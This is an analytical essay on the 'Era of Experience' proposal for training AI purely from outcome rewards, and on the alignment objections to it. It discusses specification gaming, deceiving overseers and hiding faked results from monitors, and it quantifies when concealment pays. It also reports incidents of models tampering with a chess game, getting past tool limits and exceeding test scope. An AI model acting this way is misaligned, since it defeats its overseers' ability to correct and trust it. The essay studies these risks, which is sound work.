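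The proposal is that the abilities of existing minds serve some reward, and that a machine maximising reward by trial and error could acquire most or all of the same abilities if it were a powerful enough learner. It might then amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of abilities a person has.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), a critical reply, calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and objects that the paper repeats its thesis instead of offering specific evidence. The criticism is fair when applied to the claim about minds, because whatever a squirrel does, an observer can think of some reward that it would be maximising, so no behaviour could count against the claim. The claim about machines is easier to test, because researchers can build a learner and see what it learns. In a small test of this kind,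 OpenAI rewarded programs for staying hidden in a game of hide-and-seek, and they learned to build shelters and move ramps, although these skills helped only slightly with other tasks.

The word "enough" also doesn't specify how much experience the learner would need. A reward could be enough in principle, but learning from it could take too long to be practical.

### Grounded reward

Language models usually learn in part from people's opinions of their answers. An expert rates a suggestion, or picks the better of two, before anyone has tried them. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and argue that it prevents a system from discovering methods that its raters underestimate.

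They want to use grounded rewards instead. A grounded reward measures an action's effects in the world, not a person's opinion of the action beforehand. People can still supply a grounded reward, as the first row of the table shows.

| Goal | Opinion beforehand | Grounded reward |
|---|---|---|
| A better cake | A baker rates the recipe | Someone eats the cake and reports how it tasted |
| Learning Spanish | A teacher rates the lessons | The student's exam results |
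| A stronger material | An engineer rates the design | The material's tensile strength |
| Winning at Go | An expert rates the move | The result of the game |

Rewarding a system for matching known answers, as R1-Zero's training did, is a less clear case. Answer keys are more objective than ratings, but Silver and Sutton point out that a system that learns to match experts' answers can inherit the experts' mistakes. Rewards from experiments or proof checkers don't have this weakness.

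### Ineffable Intelligence

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that this was the largest seed investment, or first round of funding, ever made in Europe.

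In a press release from Google Cloud (2026), which will supply it with computing power, Ineffable says its mission is to build a "superlearner" that "discovers all knowledge from its own experience", from elementary motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, without relying on human data. Ineffable expects this system to rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology and then go beyond them.

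*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes the plan in its strictest form, with no pretraining and no imitation. Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, who wrote it, work at Sequoia, a venture capital firm that co-led the investment. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* is less strict and allows that a small amount of human data may direct a large amount of independent learning.

The company had no product when Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reported on it in June. In September it announced six further "cofounders". One is Wojciech Czarnecki, who led the spinning-top study and will oversee Ineffable's science team. Another is Junhyuk Oh, one of the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Kahn takes Oh's arrival as a sign that the company will automate some of its own research. For now, the case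 for its plan depends on what earlier systems did and on an argument with four premises:

1. Human examples limit what a learner can reach.
2. Experience that improves along with the learner removes the limit.
3. People can measure the outcomes they want.
4. A learner can get enough experience, in simulation or in reality.

If all four are true, a system given only an outcome could find better ways of reaching it than people know. They were true in Go, or close enough for AlphaGo Zero to surpass every human player. The argument is about how many other problems are like Go in these respects.

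### Whether human examples set a limit

Silver and Sutton expect learning from human data to reach a limit, because the best data will run out and because it does not contain what nobody has discovered. In their thought experiment, a system that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that learned 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing their ideas against the world, which a system that only imitates people does not do.

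A result in mathematics is strong evidence against the premise that starting from human text confines a system to what people already know. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to computer programs and automatic tests measure which changes work best. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. AlphaEvolve's language models had begun by learning to predict text that people wrote.

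A weaker version of the premise still holds. Silver and Sutton open by claiming only that imitation "in isolation" is unlikely to surpass people across many important subjects. AlphaEvolve did not rely on imitation alone, because it built on the proposals that did well in tests. Silver and Sutton's main example, AlphaProof, began with proofs that people had written. Mathematics also suits models that start from text, because a mathematician can find and check a theorem without measuring anything. In an experimental science, such a model would still need new observations to overturn a mistake that all its sources share.

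But the weaker version only supports adding learning from results, and Ineffable also wants to leave out human data. That makes sense only if human data does lasting harm or a learner loses little without it. Huang and Lin cite Go as evidence, writing that removing human games raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. But DeepMind had made several changes at once, including a redesign of the network. In tests on identical data, the new design was worth about 1,200 points, nearly the whole difference.

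AlphaGo Master, which had the new design but began with human games, is a better comparison. Its 89–11 loss to AlphaGo Zero implies a gap of about 360 Elo points, some of which may be due to other differences between the two programs. So starting with human games may have weakened Master, but by far less than Huang and Lin suggest.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says that "prior knowledge can help" and need not conflict with learning. He objects that, in practice, researchers have tended to neglect learning when they became attached to what people already knew. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, adds in the same interview that a system's experience should include exposure to human culture. On this view, Ineffable's clean start is an experiment worth trying, but the general case for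 learning from experience does not require it.

A new method of learning is one of several candidates for getting beyond human ability. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, lists four routes: larger models and more data, new technological paradigms, better coordination among agents, and systems that improve themselves.

### Whether experience removes the limit

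A fixed collection of data teaches a learner less as the learner improves. Silver and Sutton argue that any fixed procedure for generating artificial data has the same problem, whereas a learner's own experience changes as it gets better. In Go self-play, for example, the opponent gets stronger as the player does. They write that AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and then produced 100 million more.

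More experience does not help a learner that never succeeds. Suppose a task takes ten steps, with ten possible actions at each step, and only one sequence earns a reward. A learner that acts at random succeeds once in 10 billion attempts on average. That many attempts would take about three hours in a simulator running a million per second, but about 19,000 years in the real world at one per minute.

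This is roughly what went wrong when MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, and when AlphaStar without human data did worse than StarCraft II's "very easy" opponent. Silver and Sutton propose reviving exploration methods that reward curiosity or treat untried actions optimistically. Ineffable's plan to begin with elementary motor skills could also help, because easier skills may make the first steps of a harder task much more likely. OpenAI's small Dota 2 experiment gives the proposal some support, since the agent learned to play competently with winning as its only reward. But a game between two equally bad players still has a winner to reward, while a learner trying to cure a disease has no guarantee of early success.

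The learner also has to keep what it learns. Most language models stop changing their weights once people start using them, and Sutton considers this their central weakness. Updating the weights to fit each new example can ruin the model's answers to old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Javed says that companies avoid it by collecting data from many users and training on it in one large batch, which isn't possible for a system that learns from a single stream of its own experience.

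Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" and proposes two changes. The noughts-and-crosses program used one number, α, to set how far each experience moved its estimates. Sutton would give every weight in a network its own α and have the network learn those values too. A weight with α = 0.001 moves a hundredth as far as one with α = 0.1 for the same error, so weights that store established knowledge could stay almost still while others adapt. Sutton would also keep adding new units with random weights, because an ordinary network gets random variety only at the start and gradually loses it. An existing algorithm, continual backprop, adds units in this way, and Sutton hopes to combine the two changes within a couple of years. Javed doubts that they would work on an existing language model, because a network has to be learning how to learn from the start.

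The premise is plausible but depends on methods that nobody has yet shown working together at scale. Work on language models that set their own problems has shown that new experience can easily stop being useful. Silver and Sutton would avoid this by having the learner learn from the whole world, and Javed similarly says that the world contains infinitely many things to learn. This abundance helps only if the learner can tell which of those things bring it closer to its goal.

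### Whether people can measure what they want

Silver and Sutton list dozens of quantities that could serve as grounded rewards, including cost, error rates, exam results, crop yields and energy consumption. They acknowledge that a system pursuing just one of them would not be a general assistant, so they propose a reward with two levels.

At the lower level, a neural network takes in the user's request and the available measurements and converts them into a single number, which the system learns to increase. If someone asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network to raise that satisfaction. Suppose the reward at first gives equal weight to sleep and steps. The system gets the user to walk more, but the user sleeps badly and reports feeling worse. Training then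 gives sleep more weight, and the system changes its advice. (Silver and Sutton also see this as a way to correct a badly chosen reward.)

Critics question whether a scalar reward, which is a single number, can express what people want. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes the preference for scalar rewards in *Reward is enough*. *Reward is enough* maintains that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and it treats methods that keep several objectives separate as solutions for special cases.

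A made-up choice between three drugs shows a difficulty with weighted combinations:

| Drug | Benefit | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

Suppose drug A scores 10 for benefit and 0 for safety, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 on both. Most people would choose C, because A is dangerous and B is useless. If benefit has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w for A, 10(1 − w) for B and 4 for C. At least one of A and B always totals 5 or more, so no weights will select C. If the reward is instead the lower of the two scores, C wins with 4 while the others get 0. A single number can therefore express this preference, but only if someone, or the reward network, finds the right formula. Separate scores also help if people later decide that safety matters more than they thought. A system that has learned to predict benefit and safety separately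 can apply the new priority at once, while one that has learned to predict only the combined number has to learn again.

Some outcomes are hard to use as rewards even when people can measure them exactly. In one of Silver and Sutton's examples, a system tries to reduce global warming, and its reward is based on measured levels of carbon dioxide. Those levels depend on what billions of people do, and any one action by the system would barely affect them, so the system could learn almost nothing from the reward about which of its actions had helped. Learning would be much easier for a system that designs materials, because the strength of a sample depends mainly on the system's design.

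Other outcomes are hard to measure. No program can check whether a manager has run a team well in the way that one can check a proof or test code, so success in mathematics and programming is a poor guide to success in management or teaching. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider advanced AI a transformative technology, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects on society more than the technology's capabilities do. If they are right, the reward for good management advice would depend on how quickly people changed the way they worked as well as on the quality of the advice.

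Grounded rewards could make more of these open-ended tasks suitable for training, because they require only a measurable effect, not a way to prove that an answer is right. No program can verify that an explanation is good, but a teacher can test what students remember a month later. That is a long time to wait for one reward, however. New tools can also increase the number of tasks that a program can check. Lean, for example, lets a program check proofs that would once have needed a human referee. People still have to design the test or the language first.

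### Whether there is enough experience

Ineffable appears to be relying largely on simulation. NVIDIA, which is helping the company design its computing systems, describes a shift "toward models that learn through simulation and experience". Huang and Lin write about an agent that learns from its actions in "a world built to teach it", but neither announcement describes that world.

Sutton, Silver's co-author, is sceptical of simulated worlds that people build. He and Javed propose the "big world hypothesis", that the world is massively more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. A simulator small enough for a computer to run must therefore leave out most of the world. Sutton's examples of what would be missing are wear in a robot's motors and the contents of other people's minds. He also calls it "a big mistake" to use synthetic data to get around the limits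 of human text.

Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that many newer companies train self-driving cars mainly in simulation and then adjust them for real roads. Javed replied that engineers at these companies have to keep comparing the simulation with reality and repairing it, and asked whether the only problems worth solving are those for which someone can hire a large team to build a simulation first. He concedes a good deal here, because if the cars drive well, an inaccurate simulator can still be useful for training, and his objection is to the human effort involved. But that effort does count against Ineffable's claim to work without human knowledge, since the people who build a simulated world decide what an agent can discover there. AlphaGo Zero needed very little of this work because the rules of Go completely describe its world.

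Sutton and Javed propose that the agent build its own simulator from experience, so that it can correct the simulator whenever a prediction fails. MuZero did this for board games and Atari, contrary to Sutton's claim in the interview that the field has no examples of learning a model and then planning with it. Javed more accurately claims only that no system does this with abstractions it discovered for itself. MuZero's model predicts the game one move at a time. A person planning a trip thinks about catching a flight, not about each step on the way to the airport, and a system that can't plan in such large units will struggle with goals that take months.

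The alternative is to learn directly in the real world, where attempts are slow and expensive and some mistakes are permanent. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a discussion between Silver and two particle physicists. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considered having a program learn to control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider, which a person now does. One bad error would send the protons into the wall and melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer said that reinforcement learning should do well where experiments are fast and practically free, as they were for AlphaGo, but that even harmless experiments on a physical system take time and money.

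Silver agreed that the method isn't always suitable. He recommended using it "in areas where mistakes are small", so that a system can learn from them how to avoid big ones. The advice is sensible, but it excludes many of the problems people most want to solve.

### Go and drug development compared

Silver and Sutton list medicine among the fields that learning from experience could transform. But drug development lacks almost all the features of Go that made self-play work.

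| | Go | Developing a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Exact and complete | Partly unknown, because nobody has a full model of the human body |
| Restart | Instant, from any position | Impossible with the same patient in the same condition |
| Score | A win or a loss, with no doubt about which | Several effects, good and bad, which vary from patient to patient |
| Length of one attempt | About 80 seconds at AlphaGo Zero's training speed | Often years for a clinical trial |
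| Cost of failure | A little electricity | Money, lost time and possibly harm to patients |

The length of an attempt matters because detecting a small improvement from outcomes alone can take thousands of attempts. If half of all patients recover without a new drug and 55% recover with it, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Comparing two Go programs that win 50% and 55% of their games against the same opponent likewise takes about 1,560 games for each program, or 3,120 in total. AlphaGo Zero's self-play produced that many games in under three minutes.

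Running more trials at once would help only up to a point. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, in 196 batches of 25,000, and learned from earlier batches before it played later ones. If each game were one patient's treatment and the results took a year to appear, the same process would take almost two centuries, even with 25,000 patients in treatment at a time. A better algorithm might need far fewer batches, as KataGo needed far less computation than its predecessors, but the reduction would have to be much larger than KataGo's to make this practical.

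Simulation can do part of the work. Suppose that one molecule in 1,000 would make a good drug, and that a simulator classifies molecules correctly 99% of the time. Among a million molecules, it would approve 990 of the 1,000 good ones, along with 9,990 bad ones. About 9% of the approved molecules would be good, compared with 0.1% before. Finding a good one would therefore take far fewer real tests, but about ten in eleven approved molecules would still fail. A simulator's errors also limit the benefit of longer searches, which will eventually find molecules that look excellent only because the simulator is wrong about them. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this problem, because the games it won in training were real games of Go.

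Clinical trials may not always be as slow as they are now. *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on Kapoor and colleagues, uses the same example. AI may speed up drug discovery while trials still take years, and the useful question is whether people can redesign the trials. Faster approval or better early signs of a drug's effect would shorten each attempt, but trials would still need five years to detect a side effect that takes that long to appear.

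Current designs relax some of the conditions in the table, but not all of them together. MuZero can look ahead without being given the rules, but it learned from games that it could play quickly and restart at will. Programs for poker and Stratego handle hidden information, but they are given the exact rules and the definition of winning. AlphaProof works on problems that nobody has solved, but it has a checker that determines definitively whether each step is valid. TD-Gammon, AlphaZero and R1-Zero could also make huge numbers of attempts, and failed attempts had almost no consequences. Their success is good evidence for outcome-only learning in programming, mathematics, chip design with an accurate simulator, and other work where such attempts are possible, but weak evidence for it in medicine or public policy.

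The more each attempt costs, the less wise it is to discard human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero needed only a few hours of inexpensive games to rediscover that there is more to Go than capturing stones. A drug-discovery system that began with random weights would know no chemistry and would have to find out which substances are poisonous. Human records already contain much of that information.

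## Whether a stated outcome leads to acceptable means

Even if a system could learn medicine from outcomes alone, it might achieve those outcomes by means that nobody would accept. Go hardly has this problem, because its rules define everything a player may do, and any legal way of winning is acceptable, however absurd the moves look. AlphaGo Zero could only place stones or pass, so it had no way to bribe an opponent or tamper with the score.

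Goals stated outside games usually leave out most of what people care about. A student who wants a better exam mark does not want to get it by using a stolen answer paper, even if the mark would be the same. People seldom state such conditions, because other people already know them. A system that learns only from the mark has no information about them, so whether it behaves acceptably depends on which methods happen to earn the best mark.

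### Wrong rewards and wrong goals

The classic example of specification gaming, or scoring well in a way the reward's author did not want, comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to maximise its score in the game, expecting it to learn to race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, on fire and crashing into other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without ever finishing the race.

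Goal misgeneralisation happens when a program learns a goal that matches the reward in training but not in new situations. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program usually ran past it to the end. It was still good at avoiding obstacles, but it had learned to reach the end of the level rather than to get the coin.

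The fault in the boat's case lay in the reward, which was high for driving in circles. OpenAI could have fixed this by rewarding progress along the course. The CoinRun program got no reward for running past the coin, so its reward was right, but it had learned the wrong goal from it. It needed more varied levels, which helps only if someone thinks of the feature that should vary.

Byrnes (2025) gives a more general account of goal misgeneralisation in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A system that plans ahead has to compare plans before it receives any reward for them, so it relies on its value function to estimate that reward. Training brings the estimate close to the true reward in familiar situations, but an inventive plan leads to unfamiliar ones, where the estimate may be wrong.

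Byrnes's clearest example is that many people refuse to try an addictive drug, even though it would feel good, because they expect it to ruin their lives. Their learned estimate of the consequences outweighs the brain's built-in reward. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that stops the drug from being rewarding. This is sensible for the person, but a programmer who had written the reward would find the learning system avoiding it, or even altering it, in pursuit of something else.

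### A fitness goal in numbers

Silver and Sutton give no formula for their fitness example, which combines the user's steps, sleep and heart rate. Suppose the reward is

reward = 5 × (thousands of steps a day) + 5 × (hours of sleep) + (80 − resting heart rate)

A clip-on tracker counts steps, and a ring measures sleep and heart rate. The table compares four possible results. The "With limits" column gives no credit for more than 10,000 steps, more than 8 hours of sleep or a heart rate below 60. The last column uses the same limits but leaves out steps.

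| What happens | Steps | Sleep | Heart rate | Reward | With limits | With limits, steps ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 4,000 | 6 h | 75 | 55 | 55 | 35 |
| The user exercises and sleeps more | 9,000 | 7 h | 66 | 94 | 94 | 49 |
| The tracker goes on a paint shaker | 50,000 | 6 h | 75 | 285 | 85 | 35 |
| The system fakes every reading | 50,000 | 12 h | 40 | 350 | 110 | 60 |

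Byrnes suggested the paint shaker. Under the original formula, it scores three times as high as real exercise but does nothing for the user. Limiting each reading solves this particular problem, since the shaker then scores 85 and exercise scores 94. But a system that can write all the readings itself can reach every limit and score 110. It can also start doing this on the first day, while a person needs months to lower their resting heart rate.

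Accurate readings would not make the reward safe either. Byrnes points out that the system could score well by forcing the user to exercise all day. The formula includes the number of steps but not whether the user agreed to take them. A reward based on Spanish exam results five years from now has similar gaps. Money would help with almost any way of raising the result, from hiring tutors to bribing the examiner, so the system would have a reason to get as much as it could.

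### Silver and Sutton's safety plan

Silver and Sutton accept that people will sometimes choose a bad reward. Their main safeguard is the two-level design, in which the user's satisfaction keeps adjusting the reward, so that mistakes can be corrected by trial and error. They discuss the thought experiment of a system that consumes the Earth's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. They argue that signs of human concern could change the reward long before that happened.

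The paint shaker shows how this could work. The user sees 50,000 steps on the screen but feels no fitter and reports being dissatisfied. If training then reduces the weight on steps to zero, the shaker earns no more reward than doing nothing, and exercise earns 49 compared with 35. The correction works because the user can tell that they are no fitter. It works less well against a system that fakes every reading, because that system still earns more than exercise after the change. The user would have to keep complaining until the reward no longer depended on any reading the system could fake.

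Silver and Sutton also expect the system to notice distress and change its behaviour. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver describes a system whose overall goal is human well-being and which changes its behaviour once its paperclips start to upset people. He does not claim to have the answers and calls for much more research. In their joint paper, Silver and Sutton likewise do not promise perfect alignment. They compare the process to how people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits them.

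The last part of the plan is a natural limit on speed. Progress that depends on physical experiments cannot suddenly become too fast to control. A new drug, for example, still needs trials on real patients, however clever its designer, which gives people time to react. This limit offers little protection against tampering with a sensor, which takes seconds, and it does not apply to learning inside a simulator, on which Ineffable Intelligence appears to rely.

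Silver and Sutton also acknowledge risks. Systems that pursue goals for months give people fewer chances to step in, and systems that don't think in human terms may be harder to understand. They list as a benefit that a system that learns from experience could work around broken hardware. The same skill would help it get around a lock or an off switch, unless it had learned to treat those differently.

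### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that future systems will probably learn mainly by reinforcement. The disagreement is over whether anyone knows how to make such systems safe. The objection runs as follows:

1. Any reward built from measurements can be gamed, as the fitness reward can. Adding the user's feedback to the reward doesn't help, because a system can pressure or manipulate the user into giving good feedback.
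2. The two-level design chooses among such rewards. Byrnes imagines it setting the weights on 100 measurements, and calls the result a "100-dimensional snake pit". A flexible way of choosing is no use if every option is bad.
3. Reinforcement learning works today because programmers can watch a system, switch it off when it does something unwanted, change the reward and try again.
4. A system that plans well enough in the real world will foresee this. If it expects its programmers to interfere with what it is trying to do, it will plan around them, much as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch.
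5. The most effective way around them may be to behave well while they are watching, and meanwhile gather resources or copy itself to computers they do not control. By the time they discover the problem, they may be unable to correct it.

The fourth and fifth steps matter most, and numbers can illustrate them. Suppose the fitness system gets a reward of 94 a day for honest coaching and 110 for faking the readings. Over 100 days, honesty earns 9,400 and faking earns 11,000. But if the programmers catch the faking on day 5 and shut the system down, it earns only 550. A system that cannot foresee the shutdown will fake the readings openly, and the programmers will find out and fix it. One that foresees the shutdown can do better, either by coaching honestly or by hiding the fakery.

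With these numbers, hidden faking earns more than honesty unless the chance of being caught on day 5 is above about 15%. Without the limits on each reading, faking earns 350 a day, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 77%. Monitoring can therefore make honesty the better plan, but it must be more reliable when there is more to gain from cheating, and it must stay reliable as the system gets better at hiding.

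Byrnes also argues that nothing else would restrain such a system. Someone who sees a man queueing for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but this gives the observer no reason to respect the queue. Most people respect it because they have innate drives to fit in and to care about others. Language models act somewhat like people because pretraining turns patterns in human text directly into behaviour. A system that learned everything from its own rewards would have neither source of restraint, so Byrnes expects it to be indifferent to people and to cooperate only when that benefits it.

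This is a strong argument against the claim that the two-level reward would let people steer a system reliably, but it is weaker as a prediction. Even if a reward can be gamed, a particular learner may not find the trick or come to prefer tricks in general. The argument applies to systems that can model the people who oversee them and plan over long periods. AlphaZero plans further ahead in chess than any person, but its environment contains no programmers for it to deceive. The argument is also hard to test in advance, because Byrnes expects earlier systems to look safe and profitable, and programmers to train away any warning signs. Success with those systems would therefore be little evidence against it.

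### Replies to Byrnes

One commenter on the post suggested that developers may have to solve specification gaming anyway, because a system that cheats on its tasks can't do very difficult work. If so, they would have a solution by the time systems were capable enough to need it. Byrnes replied that ordinary corrections should work on present-day models, since developers can use lying and cheating as feedback just as they use wrong answers in mathematics. In 2025 Byrnes expected companies to fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's model o3 very soon and without new ideas, but was concerned about later systems that rely much more on reinforcement learning.

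Another reader pointed out that people seem to resist some kinds of gaming. A mathematician would probably refuse a drug that gave the false feeling of having solved a famous problem, even though human brains learn partly by reinforcement. The reader explained this by suggesting that evolution did much of the learning beforehand, so people are born caring about the world and not only about their own sensations. An artificial system would have to get this concern for the world either from its design or from imitating people.

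Byrnes agreed that human kindness is a reason to think a solution exists, but disagreed that reinforcement learning must lead a system to tamper with its own reward signal. A learner tends to want whatever came just before its rewards. If a person rewards it by pressing a button, the learner will probably come to want the button pressed, and may have no interest in opening the wall to connect the wires. This is only partly reassuring, because the learner would also want to take control of the button.

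If imitating humans gives a system some of its restraint, then training it on a stated outcome instead of human examples removes that restraint along with human mistakes about Go or physics. The designers then have to build the restraint in another way, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write a reward that does this.

### What recent models have done

Language models trained on outcomes provide some evidence, though all of them were first trained on human text. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat by playing. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 tampered with the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and won no games normally. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted something similar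 in 36% of 123 runs.

AlphaZero had the same goal against the same opponent and won by playing better chess. It was a far stronger player, and it could only make legal moves. So the experiment is good evidence that a goal that is harmless within a game's rules can lead to unwanted means once a system can act outside them. But the researchers chose a task that was impossible to complete fairly, and they only observed models that had already been trained, so it is unclear from the results how much of the behaviour came from training on outcomes.

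Google has better evidence on what training does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with gaming the reward became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of gaming in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

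If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to mention them less often in the first run.

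This resembles one part of Byrnes's objection, because an attempt at correction removed the warning signs and left the behaviour. It is not evidence that the model planned to deceive, since training had penalised certain words and a model can stop writing them without foreseeing anything. The run was also small, and Google did not use it for any released model. Such a change may be harder to notice in a self-taught system. Google could notice it because the model reasoned in human language, which it had learned from human text. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese suggests that rewarding only correct answers does little to keep reasoning readable, and a system that had never learned a human language might not produce any reasoning that people could read.

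Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, has reported unwanted actions on real computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude:

- used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
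- used services that shorten web addresses to get past the limits of its own browsing tool

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations.

The address shorteners are a minor matter, but they illustrate the problem. A person who finds that a tool blocks certain pages usually understands that somebody wanted them blocked, but Claude treated the limit as another obstacle to the task. The collection can't show how often this happens, because it contains only examples that Anthropic found and chose to describe, without much detail. It also can't separate the effect of outcome rewards from that of the rest of Claude's training.

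In a test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked a model called Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, about a fifth, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its generally released models, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

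In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes this incident and earlier ones partly to poor security and partly to its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". This is close to what critics of outcome-only training predict. It also counts against Byrnes's expectation that companies would soon correct such behaviour by ordinary means, although the 2026 incidents involved different models and different conduct from o3's dishonesty.

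Human text could make these models behave either worse or better than a self-taught system. It contains stories about hackers and cheats, but also a great deal about why people shouldn't cheat. Models can pick up faults from other models too. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned from another model's answers. It traced two faults, confusion about the date and a readiness to blackmail in a contrived test, largely to that other model. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the other model's answers with those of a third model removed both faults, but deleting the prompts did not.

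Imitation can therefore be a source of bad conduct, and a system without human examples would avoid that source but would still be prone to specification gaming. The CoastRunners boat and the hiders that ran out of the play area in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment both gamed their specifications without any human text to learn from. Those programs are the more direct evidence about self-taught systems, but they were far too limited to foresee correction or conceal anything. No experiment has yet tested a self-taught system that could do either.

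### Remedies and what they cost

Developers can reward a system for taking steps that people approve of, as well as for its result. In mathematics, this can also improve the results. In OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), two models chose among solutions that another model had written. The one trained on people's ratings of individual steps picked a correct solution to 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for the one trained only on final answers. DeepSeek's developers had less success with step-by-step rewards for R1. They found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was right, and the system being trained can learn to exploit flaws in the model that scores the steps.

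How many new strategies a review rules out depends on what the reviewer looks for. A reviewer guided by human practice would probably have marked down AlphaGo's 37th move, which people would almost never play, while one who checked only for forbidden actions would have allowed it. The rules of Go likewise limit which moves are allowed without judging their merit. Where people can list what is forbidden, such a check rules out few original strategies. Outside games the list is never complete, and Claude's use of URL shorteners shows how a system can get past a restriction that covers only the most obvious method.

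**Limiting how far ahead rewards reach.** Researchers at Google DeepMind developed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. Under MONA it gets credit only for its immediate reward and for a reviewer's opinion of how useful it will be later:

ordinary credit = reward now + all later rewards

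MONA credit = reward now + reviewer's approval now

Suppose a system writes tests for a computer program, then writes the program, and its reward is the share of tests the program passes. The program passes 70% of demanding tests and all trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with this later score, so the system learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for that step is only the reviewer's rating, say 0.9 for demanding tests and 0.2 for trivial ones, so the system gains nothing by making its later task easier. It could still cheat within a single step, for example by replacing the tests with a command that always reports a pass.

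The noughts-and-crosses program learned to open well because the value of a win spread backward to earlier moves. MONA removes this process. A system trained with MONA can carry out a step better than its reviewer could, because judging a step is often easier than finding it, but it cannot learn a long plan if the reviewer doesn't see the plan's value. Byrnes notes that Silver and Sutton welcome effective strategies that people don't understand, while the MONA researchers, at the company where Silver then worked, treat them as a danger. Byrnes considers MONA too restrictive and thinks that general intelligence probably requires long-term goals, but he regards this requirement as bad news.

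**Learning the reward from people.** Instead of writing a formula, developers can show people pairs of results and train a network to predict which they prefer. A common version gives each result a score r and assumes that

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two options have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%, and it rises to 73% if the first scores 1 point higher. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made, and the score then serves as the reward. This reward can reflect wishes that nobody knows how to write down, such as not wanting a coach who forces people to exercise.

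The reward still reflects only what people can see. In an early experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it had succeeded. Judging results afterward, as Silver and Sutton prefer, rules out far fewer new strategies than judging plans beforehand. But it also leaves more room for results that only appear good, and any harm has already happened by the time people judge.

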